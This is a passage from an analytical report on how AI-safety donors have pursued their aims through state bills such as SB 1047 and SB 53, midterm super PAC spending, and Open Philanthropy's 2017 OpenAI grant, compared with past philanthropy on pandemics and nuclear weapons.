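In California an outside group can formally sponsor a bill, which usually means helping to draft it and lobbying for it. SB 1047, which Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced in February 2024, had three sponsors. The one closest to the movement's donors was the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, which has received grants from Open Philanthropy. Encode began in 2020 as a student campaign against biased algorithms in the courts, and its backers have included the Omidyar Network, the philanthropic organisation of eBay's founder. Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic inequality, wanted the public computing cluster that the bill proposed. The Future of Life Institute, which had received a cryptocurrency gift from Vitalik Buterin, supported the bill without sponsoring it.

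The bill covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold probably no model had yet crossed. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety plan and be able to shut the model down. The developer would also have had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as a cyberattack causing at least $500 million in damage or mass casualties from a biological weapon. Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year, and the state attorney general could have sued.

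OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill, as did Nancy Pelosi and several other California Democrats in Congress. OpenAI argued that Congress should regulate the most powerful models, so that companies would not face different rules in each state. Other opponents worried that the bill would harm open models, which anyone can download and alter, because a developer cannot shut down copies on other people's computers or foresee everything their owners will do with them. Critics also pointed out that Dan Hendrycks, who ran the Center for AI Safety, had co-founded a company that sold AI safety tools and might profit from the law. He gave up his stake in the company.

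Wiener amended the bill repeatedly, narrowing the shutdown requirement to copies the developer controlled and dropping a proposed state agency. He also limited the attorney general's power to seek penalties before harm occurred, as Anthropic had asked. Anthropic then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but did not fully endorse it.

Both houses passed the bill by wide margins, but Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it regulated models by their size and cost rather than their use, so it would cover a large model doing harmless work but not a small one making decisions about a power grid. That criticism is reasonable, but the sponsors had chosen the threshold to spare small companies and because they expected the worst dangers to appear first in the largest models. Newsom had also heard from an industry that matters a great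 deal to the state's economy, though nobody outside his office can say how far that swayed him.

### What SB 53 left out

Newsom asked a group of experts to advise him on regulating advanced AI. The group was co-led by the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had publicly opposed SB 1047. While they worked, Wiener introduced SB 53, which at first contained only two of SB 1047's less disputed parts, protection for whistleblowers and the public computing cluster. In their final report in June 2025, the experts favoured making companies disclose their safety practices and report incidents, and Wiener added those duties the next month. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

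| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (law) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | write, follow and publish with redactions | the same, for developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Duty to take reasonable care against catastrophe | yes | no |
| Ability to shut a model down | yes | no |
| Yearly outside audit | yes, from 2026 | no |
| Reporting a serious incident | within 72 hours | within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
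| Largest penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, more for repeat violations | $1 million per violation |

The penalties in SB 1047 and SB 53 differ more than they may appear to. SB 1047 allowed a fine of up to $10 million for a first violation involving a model whose computing cost $100 million, and the limit rose with the computing cost. SB 53's maximum fine would be very small relative to the revenue of a company that takes in $500 million.

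The largest developers already published safety plans voluntarily, so SB 53 mostly required them to keep doing so and to be truthful about it. Anthropic endorsed the bill, and OpenAI later said it had not opposed it. Because the bill followed his own experts' advice, Newsom could also sign it without appearing to reverse himself. Encode and the sister organisation of Economic Security California Action were sponsors again, this time with the Secure AI Project, whose co-founder Nick Beckstead had led the FTX Future Fund.

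The advocates probably made a difference here, since a veto often ends a bill's chances and they had the staff to come back right away with another. But they won much less than they had asked for. A company can comply with SB 53 by publishing a poor safety plan and following it, and the state has no power to demand a better one.

New York also weakened its RAISE Act before it became law. Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes got a version through the legislature in June 2025 that would have barred companies from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December only after securing changes that removed the ban and brought the rest closer to California's law, though New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Illinois legislators have also taken up a bill on advanced AI, SB 315.

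### OpenAI's subpoenas

Less than two weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, wrote that a sheriff's deputy had brought a subpoena from OpenAI to his home during dinner that August. Elon Musk was suing OpenAI over its plan to become a more conventional company, and OpenAI used that case to demand documents from at least seven non-profits, including Encode, the Future of Life Institute and the Midas Project, a small watchdog. Calvin said OpenAI wanted his private messages about SB 53 with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. He accused the company of using Musk's lawsuit to intimidate critics while the bill was still before the legislature.

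Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had entered the dispute by filing a brief on Musk's side, and that OpenAI was entitled to ask who was paying for it. He added that companies routinely send subpoenas and that deputies often deliver them. Encode denied that Musk funded it.

Kwon's explanation covers the questions about Musk's money reasonably well, but it does not explain why OpenAI needed Encode's messages about a state bill. It also fits the Midas Project poorly, because that group had taken no part in the lawsuit. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, said that insurers refused to cover it after the subpoena. Even Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's work on its mission, publicly criticised the subpoenas. Whatever OpenAI intended, a subpoena forces a group with a handful of staff to spend money on lawyers, and donors may hesitate to support a group if their names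 could end up in a court file.

### The Oregon primary

The movement's first big election campaign came in 2022, when Carrick Flynn, the former FHI administrator, ran for Congress in a new Oregon district on a promise to prevent pandemics. Protect Our Future, a super PAC financed by Sam Bankman-Fried, spent more than $10 million to help him win the Democratic nomination. Flynn had spent much of his adult life outside Oregon, and few voters had heard of him. His opponents and the local press asked why a cryptocurrency billionaire based in the Bahamas wanted him in Congress. When a super PAC allied with the House Democratic leadership added about $1 million, several rival candidates jointly condemned the spending.

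Andrea Salinas, a state legislator with strong local support, won by about 37% to 18%. The super PAC had spent over $750 for each of Flynn's roughly 13,000 votes. People in the movement concluded that outside money can become the main issue in a campaign, especially when nothing else about the candidate stands out as much. The result does not prove that the money made Flynn lose, because without it an unknown newcomer would probably have lost to Salinas anyway and might have finished well below second. Protect Our Future also backed more established Democrats that year, many of whom won with far less attention.

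### Who paid in 2026

In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which would have stopped California and New York from enforcing their laws. The Senate rejected it 99 to 1. In August investors and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched Leading the Future, a super PAC that supports light federal rules that would override state ones. Business Standard's *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) reports that Andreessen Horowitz and its two founders gave it $50 million and that Brockman and his wife gave $25 million. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, set up Public First to oppose Leading the Future, with separate super PACs for candidates from each party.

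The two sides' spending is hard to compare because published totals count different things. Public First says it spent more than $63 million on the midterms, while Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) gives much lower figures from federal election filings. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026), published by Axios three weeks before the vote, gives a count that includes donations by individuals.

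| Count | For lighter regulation | For stronger regulation |
|---|---|---|
| NDTV Profit, after the vote | at least $54M (Leading the Future) | over $63M (Public First, by its own account) |
| Gage, filings to 6 November | $27.9M (several groups) | $44.4M (several groups) |
| Curi, 14 October | not given | $48M (groups and individual donors) |

Federal filings leave out spending on state races, such as the at least $2 million that Leading the Future spent on Florida's governor. They also leave out many advertisements that praise a politician without asking anyone to vote. These omissions probably explain some of the gap.

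Anthropic was the largest known source of Public First's money. It gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, the network's 501(c)(4), and Gage puts its gifts at $40 million by November. Birnbaum's *Anthropic pledges $20 million to candidates who favor AI safety* described the first gift as nearly everyone then understood it, as money for candidates. But Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* reported that the company had barred the group from using that $20 million to influence federal elections. Neither side had mentioned the condition until Transformer asked whether the gift was legal, since government contractors may not make political contributions. Transformer thought the silence had helped Public First, because politicians and other donors believed it had far more to spend on campaigns than it did.

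The condition may matter less than it appears to. Lawyers usually read the tax rules as requiring a 501(c)(4) to keep its election work below half of its spending. If Public First Action spent $40 million of Anthropic's money on public education, it could spend almost $40 million from other donors on elections. Its education work can also look a lot like campaigning. In one advertisement, the group told people in New Jersey that the state needed leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer and asked them to call him about AI safeguards.

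The money for the super PACs had to come from donors other than Anthropic. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* calculated in April that at least $5.5 million had reached them through Public First Action from undisclosed donors other than Anthropic. Six people had given openly, including the Anthropic researchers Jan Leike and Peter Lofgren and others with links to effective altruism. The largest of these gifts, which preceded Dario Amodei's $1 million, was $500,000 from Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at Berkeley. Cohen said that hiding donors in this way "seems pretty standard". The practice is standard, but Public First also lists transparency among its main demands of AI companies, and its opponent's super PACs named all their donors.

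If Public First's own total is right and Anthropic gave no more than $40 million, other donors gave at least $23 million. Because so many donors' names are secret, it is impossible to tell how much of that came from people who prioritize existential risk and how much came from staff of AI companies. Good Ventures has to stay out of elections, so its money is not in these accounts, at least directly.

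The $48 million that Curi reported is not an answer either, because it includes Guardrails Alliance, which raised $11.7 million. According to Gage, that group's backers include teachers' unions as well as AI workers. They care mainly about who controls AI and whether it takes people's jobs.

Even a full list of donors would only partly answer the question. Leike leads alignment research at an AI company. Aryan Bhatt, another donor, works at Redwood Research, which Coefficient Giving largely funds. Jacob Eliosoff runs a cryptocurrency investment fund and belongs to New York's effective altruism community. He told Curi that he gave because he did not want politicians to be afraid of a rich opponent. Some watchdogs classify the money differently. Campaign Legal Center counts Anthropic, OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz as part of a single AI industry that, with its executives, had given over $180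 million to political groups before the midterms.

### The fight over Alex Bores

The most expensive contest was the June Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan, in which Bores, the co-author of the RAISE Act, came second. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him. ynet's *תבוסה לענקיות ה-AI* (2026), an Israeli article based on Politico's reporting, puts the total from all groups that favoured regulation at $19 million.

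Leading the Future had shown that legislators who write AI laws could face millions of dollars of attack advertising. The industry's donors spent $8 million opposing one supporter of regulation, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, as Stan (2026) notes in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Lasher later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies, according to Hashim and Irwin (2026) in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*.

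The victory also hurt Leading the Future. OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman cancelled a second gift of $25 million, and the super PAC reported no new donations between July and September. Hashim and Irwin work for Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, but these facts come from filings and other newspapers.

After that both networks became more careful. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, analysed their filings for The Intercept in late October and found that they had put $50.7 million into primaries and only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races. They also seldom talked about AI in public. The advertisements quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) praise one candidate for standing up to drug companies and another for her loyalty to Trump. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign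 Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, looked at more than 300 online campaigns and found ads saying that a Democrat in Utah had "fought back against MAGA" and that a Republican in Texas was a "MAGA warrior". Voters would have had no reason to connect these ads with AI, so the donors avoided the kind of attention that Flynn received in Oregon.

### Why counting winners says little

Public First backed 17 congressional candidates, and 10 of them (59%) won on election day. Leading the Future backed 48, and 41 of them (85%) won, with two races still undecided when Bloomberg counted. Carson nevertheless called the result a "crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation.

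A super PAC can have an excellent win record without influencing any election. If it supports 40 candidates who each have a 98% chance of winning and eight who each have a 25% chance, it should expect about 41 wins even if its advertising changes nobody's mind. Leading the Future spent mostly on safe seats in the autumn, and it lost all three of the competitive general-election races that Gage says it picked. By contrast, a group that raises its candidates' chances from 40% to 50% in ten close races gains one seat on average, which is a very good result for a campaign group, even though it should expect half its candidates to lose.

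The political climate also distorts the figures. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. Public First's Democrats in competitive districts won, and most of its Republicans lost. In one Florida district, its Republican lost to a Democrat whom Leading the Future supported, a result that reflects the political climate more than either group's advertising. White (2026) reports in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that most of the AI and cryptocurrency industries' money in competitive races backed losers, but the cryptocurrency groups spent so much more that the combined figure is a poor guide to AI.

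Losing candidates can also overstate the effect of money. Al Olszewski told the Los Angeles Times that he "got crushed" in a Montana primary after a super PAC linked to OpenAI's co-founder spent $877,000 on his opponent. He lost by 30 points, and the advertising is unlikely to have moved that many voters.

For comparison, PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard* (2026), a little-known tracker based on election filings, finds that 44% of all outside money in the general election backed the winner, and that the side with more outside money won 230 of 332 two-candidate races (69%). The win rate is weak evidence that money affects results, because donors like to support candidates who are likely to win.

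How campaign money can affect policy depends on the candidate. Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote Colorado's AI law, both won House seats with Public First's help. They already agreed with the group, so its money mattered only if they would otherwise have lost. Money spent on a safe incumbent with no record on AI cannot affect the election, so it matters only if it changes what the politician does afterwards. Leading the Future has had some disappointments with politicians it supported. Byron Donalds accepted its help in Florida and then came out in favour of state AI rules. It also spent $200,000 on Nathaniel Moran, a congressman who had co-sponsored an AI Kill Switch Act.

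Some influence would not appear in any of these records. A legislator who saw what happened to Bores might decide not to write a bill, or might see how much Public First spent to defend him and decide it was safe to write one. Voters' opinions may outweigh both effects. In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good.

Donors also need fewer allies to stop a federal law than to pass one. A bill must get through both houses and avoid a veto, and most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so 41 senators can usually block one. That helps the industry oppose new federal duties. But Leading the Future also wants Congress to override state laws, which requires the same 60 votes, and state laws such as SB 53 stay in force if Congress does nothing.

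## How have these strategies fared with pandemics and nuclear weapons?

Governments had experts on epidemics and nuclear weapons long before anyone paid for AI safety research, so donors could work with agencies, laboratories and professors who already knew these subjects. The results have varied widely. In 1991, researchers with foundation money helped to win a programme that later dismantled thousands of Soviet nuclear weapons. Three decades later, after spending about $100 million on a related problem, the MacArthur Foundation concluded that it would not reach its goals in time.

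### Pandemic preparedness before and after COVID-19

Some of Open Philanthropy's largest early biosecurity grants went to established organisations. In 2017 it gave $16 million to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which had studied bioterrorism and epidemics since 1998. It also gave about $6 million to the biological programme of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit founded by the broadcaster Ted Turner and the former senator Sam Nunn. NTI (2022) says it works with governments to reduce threats, including the misuse of dangerous biological agents.

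In October 2019 the two organisations and the Economist Intelligence Unit published the Global Health Security Index, which scored 195 countries on their readiness for an epidemic. The United States came first and Britain second. Within months both had some of the worst COVID-19 outbreaks in the rich world. The index measured laboratories, plans and laws, but could not predict whether leaders would use them well. Still, it was more accurate than the ranking suggests. Its creators had warned that no country was fully prepared and had put the United States near the bottom for access to health care. In 2023 researchers, several of them from NTI, found that higher-scoring countries had fewer excess deaths after adjustment for age and under-reporting.

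The grants may have helped more by supporting people the government later needed. Beth Cameron, who had led NTI's biological programme, returned to the White House in 2021 to run its office for global health security. Tom Inglesby, the director of the Johns Hopkins centre, advised the White House on its COVID-19 response. Both were prominent in the field before Open Philanthropy funded their organisations, so it can claim only part of the credit.

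COVID-19 led to surprisingly little spending on protection against the next pandemic. In September 2021 the White House proposed spending $65 billion over seven to ten years on faster vaccines, better tests and protective equipment. Donors from the movement supported the campaign for such spending, and Carrick Flynn ran for Congress in Oregon mainly on pandemic prevention, but lost. Congress provided only a small part of the money, even though COVID-19 had killed about a million Americans by then.

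### Mirror bacteria

Open Philanthropy has so far had more success with mirror bacteria, a danger that few people had heard of. Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, called left-handed and right-handed. Natural life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Immune cells and enzymes recognise molecules partly by their shape, so they might fail to detect or break down such an organism, and the viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect it. It could not digest much ordinary food, but it could live on nutrients that have no handedness.

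Nobody has made a mirror bacterium, though several laboratories had taken early steps towards one. In December 2024, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) published *Confronting risks of mirror life* in *Science*, warning against going further. Two of the paper's 38 authors later wrote in Think Global Health's *Mirror Life* that scientists might be able to build such organisms within 10 to 30 years, and that some of the signatories had spent years working towards the technology. The signatories included two Nobel laureates and 16 members of national academies, as well as Inglesby. His involvement suggests that the 2017 funding for his centre was still having an effect seven years later, on a subject that neither he nor the funder is likely to have had in mind at the time.

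A 299-page technical report published with the article concluded that robust mirror bacteria could plausibly spread through the environment unchecked and infect an unusually wide range of animals and plants, as well as people. *Mirror bacteria* (2024), from AMR.Solutions, a newsletter for specialists in drug-resistant infections, called the findings "absolutely terrifying". The specialists' alarm matters because they had no connection with the movement and could understand the immunology. But no one can test the central claim without making the organism, so even they had to judge it from how ordinary bacteria behave.

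According to *Technical Report on Mirror Bacteria*, Open Philanthropy helped to support the work. It then joined the Sloan, Packard and Gordon and Betty Moore foundations and the technology entrepreneur Patrick Collison in funding the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which coordinates the scientific follow-up. None of the three foundations specialises in existential risk, so their support suggests that the argument had persuaded people outside the movement. The J. Craig Venter Institute's *Risks of mirror bacteria* states that neither the institute nor the three authors on its staff who helped lead the project received funding for the research.

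The broad discussion that the paper called for has taken place. In 2025 scientists met at the Institut Pasteur in Paris and the University of Manchester to discuss where research should stop. That limit is hard to set because single mirror-image molecules are useful. The body breaks them down slowly, which could make them good drugs, and chemists who work on them do not want to lose funding over an organism they do not intend to make. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium on creating mirror-image cells, but its advice is not binding. In the spring of 2026 Coefficient Giving was still inviting proposals for ways to govern mirror biology and keep mirror life "out of reach", so governments presumably had not settled the matter.

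This is an unusually good result for a donor. A modest grant brought together most of the people whose opinion counted, and several of them gave up a line of research. It is uncertain how much credit the donor deserves, since biologists had known for years that mirror life might be dangerous and might eventually have raised the alarm themselves. But even if the early warning only brought the discussion forward, it was useful, because it is much easier to abandon an experiment before anyone has a working mirror cell.

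### From policy to respirators

Coefficient Giving reports that its biosecurity grants rose from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025 and had passed $150 million by September 2026. In both 2024 and 2025, they totaled a little under a fifth of what it committed to AI safety, security and field-building. Chris Bakerlee, who works on biosecurity for the funder, estimates that about 160 people work full-time on biological threats to humanity's survival, while Stephen McAleese counted about 1,100 people in AI safety.

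Much of the new money is for physical protection. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who leads the programme, has a plan with four parts, which Coefficient Giving lists in a footnote to its annual letter:

- protective equipment, especially elastomeric respirators (reusable rubber masks with replaceable filters)
- "biohardening", or making buildings and infrastructure safer against germs
- detection systems that can pick up a pathogen nobody has seen before
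- medical treatments and vaccines that scientists can produce quickly

The plan is based on the belief that engineered pathogens are far more dangerous than natural ones and that AI will help more people design them. Attackers could choose from a vast number of possible pathogens, but a pathogen can enter the body in only a few ways, mainly through the lungs. A good respirator works against all airborne pathogens, including ones nobody predicted, even if a treaty fails or a laboratory ignores the rules.

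The move away from policy is only partial. In its 2026 call for biosecurity proposals, Coefficient Giving still offered to fund advocacy, including campaigns for mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders. It placed new detection systems and medical countermeasures, two of the plan's four parts, outside its core priorities and told applicants it was much less likely to fund work on them. It may be funding that work through other grants, but the call suggests that it currently gives equipment priority over detection.

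The funder has supported ProEquip, which works on respirator stockpiles for people who keep essential services running, and Blueprint Biosecurity, which develops protective equipment and ways to disinfect air. It also suggested that applicants might turn household textiles into air filters or design a cheap device to check whether a respirator leaks. Staff especially wanted applicants who would judge themselves by a concrete result. This work is easier to assess than most policy grants because a funder can count respirators, though the count does not show whether the right people would get them in time.

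Donors also cannot replace governments by buying protective equipment themselves. At an illustrative price of $30 each, the whole $150 million would buy five million respirators with spare filters, enough for many essential workers but far too few for a large country. Someone would also have to store and distribute them. The United States drew heavily on its emergency stock of masks during the 2009 flu pandemic and had not fully replaced them when COVID-19 arrived. Coefficient Giving's call therefore includes advocacy for government stockpiles, which would need support from the legislators who turned down most of the earlier preparedness money.

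### How foundations helped to secure Soviet weapons

In 1983, when Cold War tensions were high, the Carnegie Corporation started a programme called Avoiding Nuclear War. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Investments in Nuclear Security* (2012) describes grants for research on arms control and for contacts between American and Soviet experts. MacArthur paid for similar work. It made seven grants to the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, between 1984 and 1989, the last worth $5 million. With this support, Ashton Carter at Harvard, William Perry at Stanford and John Steinbruner at Brookings worked on "cooperative security", under which the two countries would help each other secure their weapons.

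By 1991 the Soviet Union was breaking up, with some 27,000 nuclear weapons on its territory. *Nunn-Lugar Report* (Soskis, 2013) collects the main accounts of what happened next. It was part of research on past philanthropy for the organization that later became Open Philanthropy.

| 1991 | Event |
|---|---|
| August | After a failed coup in Moscow, Senator Sam Nunn meets Mikhail Gorbachev and returns convinced that the weapons are in danger |
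| About 13 November | Nunn and Representative Les Aspin withdraw a proposal for Soviet aid because it lacks support |
| 19 November | Carnegie's president, David Hamburg, brings Carter, Perry and Steinbruner to meet Nunn and Senator Richard Lugar; Carter stays behind to help their aides draft a bill |
| 21 November | Carter briefs 16 senators over breakfast |
| 25 November | The Senate passes the Nunn-Lugar amendment by 86 votes to 8 |
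| 12 December | President George H. W. Bush signs it |

Carter and Perry later dated the vote to 28 November, but that was Thanksgiving Day, so the earlier date is more likely. By 2009 the programme had dismantled or eliminated 7,514 warheads, 768 intercontinental missiles and 32 nuclear submarines.

Several of Soskis's sources treat the failed Nunn-Aspin proposal as a kind of scientific control. It had much in common with the Nunn-Lugar proposal that followed, but senators heard Carter's analysis only before the vote on the second. This comparison overstates the foundations' influence, because other things changed in the two weeks between the proposals. Nunn found a Republican partner in Lugar, and they presented the money as protection for Americans instead of foreign aid. Soviet officials and researchers also came to Washington and told senators how bad the situation was. According to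 one dissertation that Soskis used, these visitors did more than anyone else to convey the urgency.

The senators' aides were already working on a similar scheme when Carter arrived. Soskis concludes that Nunn might well have passed a law without the foundations' help, but almost certainly not as quickly. Speed mattered because Congress was about to adjourn for the year and the Soviet Union dissolved in late December. Soskis's sources were mostly participants and the Carnegie Corporation itself, who had reason to overstate their own role, and he could not establish how much the foundations had spent in total. The case therefore supports the idea that private money can help bring about much larger public spending, but nobody can calculate a reliable return from it.

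The foundations also had some influence after the vote. Perry became defence secretary under President Clinton, and Carter worked under him to carry out the programme. Nunn helped to start NTI after he left the Senate, so one of the movement's main biosecurity grantees exists partly because of the politics of Soviet warheads.

### MacArthur's withdrawal

MacArthur's last nuclear strategy had the much larger aim of ending production of the highly enriched uranium and plutonium used in weapons and eliminating existing stocks. The foundation hoped that a more stable system of treaties by 2025 would lead to a worldwide agreement by 2030. *2020 Evaluation & Learning Synthesis* (Gienapp, Chew and colleagues, 2020) evaluated the strategy for the foundation after it had made 228 grants worth $100.8 million.

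The evaluators found that grantees had helped bring about several useful decisions. The United States closed a plutonium plant in South Carolina and funded research into submarine fuel that could not be used in a bomb. Grantees also kept unofficial talks open between hostile countries. But the treaties were collapsing. President Trump had withdrawn from the nuclear deal with Iran and from a treaty with Russia on intermediate-range missiles, and his senior officials had little interest in outside experts who favoured such agreements. The evaluators saw no "clear line of sight" from the grants to the foundation's larger goals.

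MacArthur announced in early 2021 that it would leave the field after a final $30 million of grants. In *Hard Choices and Inspiring Creativity*, the foundation gave the missing line of sight as its reason. Some people who followed the decision suspected that internal politics and new priorities had mattered more. The evaluation alone would have been a weak reason to leave the field, since Gienapp and her colleagues had assessed one strategy during a hostile presidency. Carnegie had funded its programme for eight years before Nunn-Lugar, and an evaluator who visited in 1989 would have found many papers and meetings but no law. But a foundation that always waits for the next political opening can never discover that its strategy is wrong.

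In *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy*, Toma (2022) estimated private nuclear funding at about $47 million a year, including $15 million from MacArthur, but the foundation put its own share at 45%. Toma had worked in philanthropy for more than 15 years, and a grant from Founders Pledge's Patient Philanthropy Fund supported her report. She expected Longview Philanthropy to replace about $10 million a year but still predicted a "massive, potentially irreversible, brain drain".

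MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024) describes some of what followed. The final grants included $12.8 million for ten organisations that the rest of the field relied on. Nearly half of the ten found some replacement money, but most worried that they could not continue as before. A few grantees also noticed that women and people of colour who had recently entered the field were the first to leave, although the final grants were partly meant to bring in new people. The findings come from interviews, many with people who had lost a funder, and include no count of jobs, so they do not prove Toma's prediction. But the field had clearly become poorer and more anxious just as Russia was threatening to use nuclear weapons in Ukraine.

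### How Longview chooses nuclear grants

Longview hired Carl Robichaud to run its nuclear programme, gaining the contacts and knowledge he had built up over more than a decade leading Carnegie's nuclear grantmaking. Longview is most concerned about a war between great powers, whereas MacArthur's last strategy concentrated on weapons material. Robichaud argues that even a nuclear war that left most people alive could make other catastrophes more likely, for example by pushing frightened governments to rely on AI they do not understand or to prepare for biological warfare.

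Robichaud co-manages Longview's Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund, and Longview belongs to a consortium with Carnegie, Founders Pledge and others. In its 2026 call, the consortium asked applicants to show a plausible link between their work and lower risk (Carnegie Corporation of New York, *Second Call for Proposals*, 2026). After making a grant, Longview staff check in regularly and ask whether the grant has made the world better, how it compares with their expectations and whether they would make it again.

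Those questions are sensible, but MacArthur already had something close to a plausible link. Its theory of change also led step by step from research to fewer weapons, and it failed at the steps where governments had to act. Longview could have the same trouble, particularly since New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026.

Money is also scarce. According to Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund*, nearly 500 applicants sought support in the consortium's first round. The members awarded $5.4 million, about 8% of the more than $68 million in proposals they found promising. The market is very different for AI safety researchers, whose largest funder says it cannot hire enough people to give its money away.

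### How AI compares

Existing expertise helped the donors in 1991. The senators' aides could draft a bill on the day of Carter's briefing because they already understood arms control. Few congressional offices knew as much about AI in 2023, so donors have paid for fellows as well as ideas. But expertise did not stop the United States from handling COVID-19 badly, and MacArthur's grantees could not save a treaty despite their thorough knowledge of plutonium.

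Secrecy also matters, though it does not explain which efforts succeeded and which failed. The Soviet arsenal was secret, yet Carter's team learned enough from outside to frighten 16 senators. Biosecurity researchers often censor themselves because a detailed warning could help an attacker. The mirror bacteria group could more safely publish 299 pages because the organism was at least a decade away. In AI, companies hold much of the evidence about their own models, and California's SB 53 does not require them to give an outside auditor access.

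The results depend more on what people had to give up. Under Nunn-Lugar, the US defence budget paid American contractors to move and secure the warheads, and Soviet officials had asked for the help. The biologists who stopped working towards mirror cells had no product to lose. MacArthur, however, asked governments to give up materials and weapons they considered vital. By Toma's figures, the United States alone was spending more than $63 billion a year on its nuclear forces.

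Pandemic preparedness fits this pattern less neatly. No powerful industry fought the $65 billion plan, and vaccine and mask makers would have profited from it, but Congress refused most of the money once the emergency seemed to be passing. Nunn and Lugar, by contrast, won their vote while the danger was still in the news.

AI companies have far more to lose than the biologists working on mirror life did, because they already sell the technology. Some of their investors and executives have spent tens of millions of dollars to keep regulation light. A donor who wants a result like the one in Science would have to find a dangerous-looking AI technique that no company depends on yet.

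## Should the work go through AI companies, officials or the public?

AI companies will not give up their products as easily as the biologists gave up mirror cells, and people in the movement disagree about how to restrain the companies. Some try to influence them from within. Others prefer to persuade officials, mostly in private, to write rules that bind every company. A growing number think that neither approach will work until voters demand a pause.

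The case for working inside AI companies is based on access. A handful of companies own the most capable models, and their staff decide how to test them and when to release them. A researcher or director there can object before a release, while an outsider may learn of a problem only afterwards. A company can also change its plans in days, while a law can take years. Open Philanthropy took this view in 2017, and Holden Karnofsky, who led it then, now works at Anthropic.

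But a careful company may fall behind a careless one, and only governments can bind them all. Leicht wants donors to help presidential hopefuls in both parties find sensible things to say about AI safety before 2028, and to help a divided Congress act. His example is a draft bill of nearly 300 pages by Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican. The bill would turn the most ambitious state laws on advanced AI into federal law and strengthen the government's AI testing centre. In return, Congress would override many state laws, as the industry has long wanted. People who understand the details have to negotiate such a bargain, preferably without the backlash Leicht expects from heavy spending.

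Robert Wiblin makes the best case for going to the public in 80,000 Hours' *Feel powerless about AI risk?*. He thinks the US government could easily stop a race towards superintelligence if that were its top priority, because only a few thousand people have the expertise to build it. They also need tens of billions of dollars' worth of machines, which come from a handful of factories and sit in enormous buildings at known locations. Politicians dread being blamed for a disaster after ignoring warnings, but most voters do not yet care enough about AI to make them act. Wiblin is less convincing on China, where he suggests technical briefings, concessions, threats and, as a last resort, sabotage. Threats and sabotage could provoke the kind of great-power conflict that Longview's nuclear programme tries to prevent.

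### The $30 million grant to OpenAI

When OpenAI was still a non-profit, it asked Open Philanthropy about money for safety research. Open Philanthropy proposed a partnership instead, according to its *OpenAI general support* (2017). It would give $10 million a year for three years, and Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee its safety and governance work. He planned to visit about once a week and to argue for alignment research and serious analysis of future policy problems.

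Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from its partnership with OpenAI, though it thought the money would probably do some good too. It justified the unusual size of the grant with a forecast that has held up very well: if AI able to transform society arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over events than any organisation that only studied the risks.

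Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI, advised Open Philanthropy on technical questions and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed these ties, but two of the advisers best able to assess OpenAI still worked there.

The Amodeis left OpenAI at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic. Karnofsky, by then Daniela's husband, gave up his board seat in 2021 because of the conflict of interest. Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy analyst, joined the board that year. In November 2023 she and three other directors fired Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, and he returned within five days. Toner then left the board.

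The non-profit survives as the OpenAI Foundation. Its main asset is a 26 per cent stake in the company, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 billion OpenAI Foundation has other nonprofits on edge*. Most of its directors also sit on the company's board (Inside Philanthropy, 2026), so the people meant to hold the company to its mission are largely supervising themselves. Christiano is now one of the foundation's directors.

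In 2017 Open Philanthropy said it would judge the grant by whether OpenAI had become a significant force for reducing AI risk, or whether the funder's involvement was "tangibly helping" it to become one. The best evidence on the second question comes from 2023, when directors with ties to the movement had the legal power to remove the chief executive, but not enough support among employees and investors to make the decision last. It is also unclear whether the grant had anything to do with Toner's appointment to the board, four years after Karnofsky joined.

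### What difference the money made

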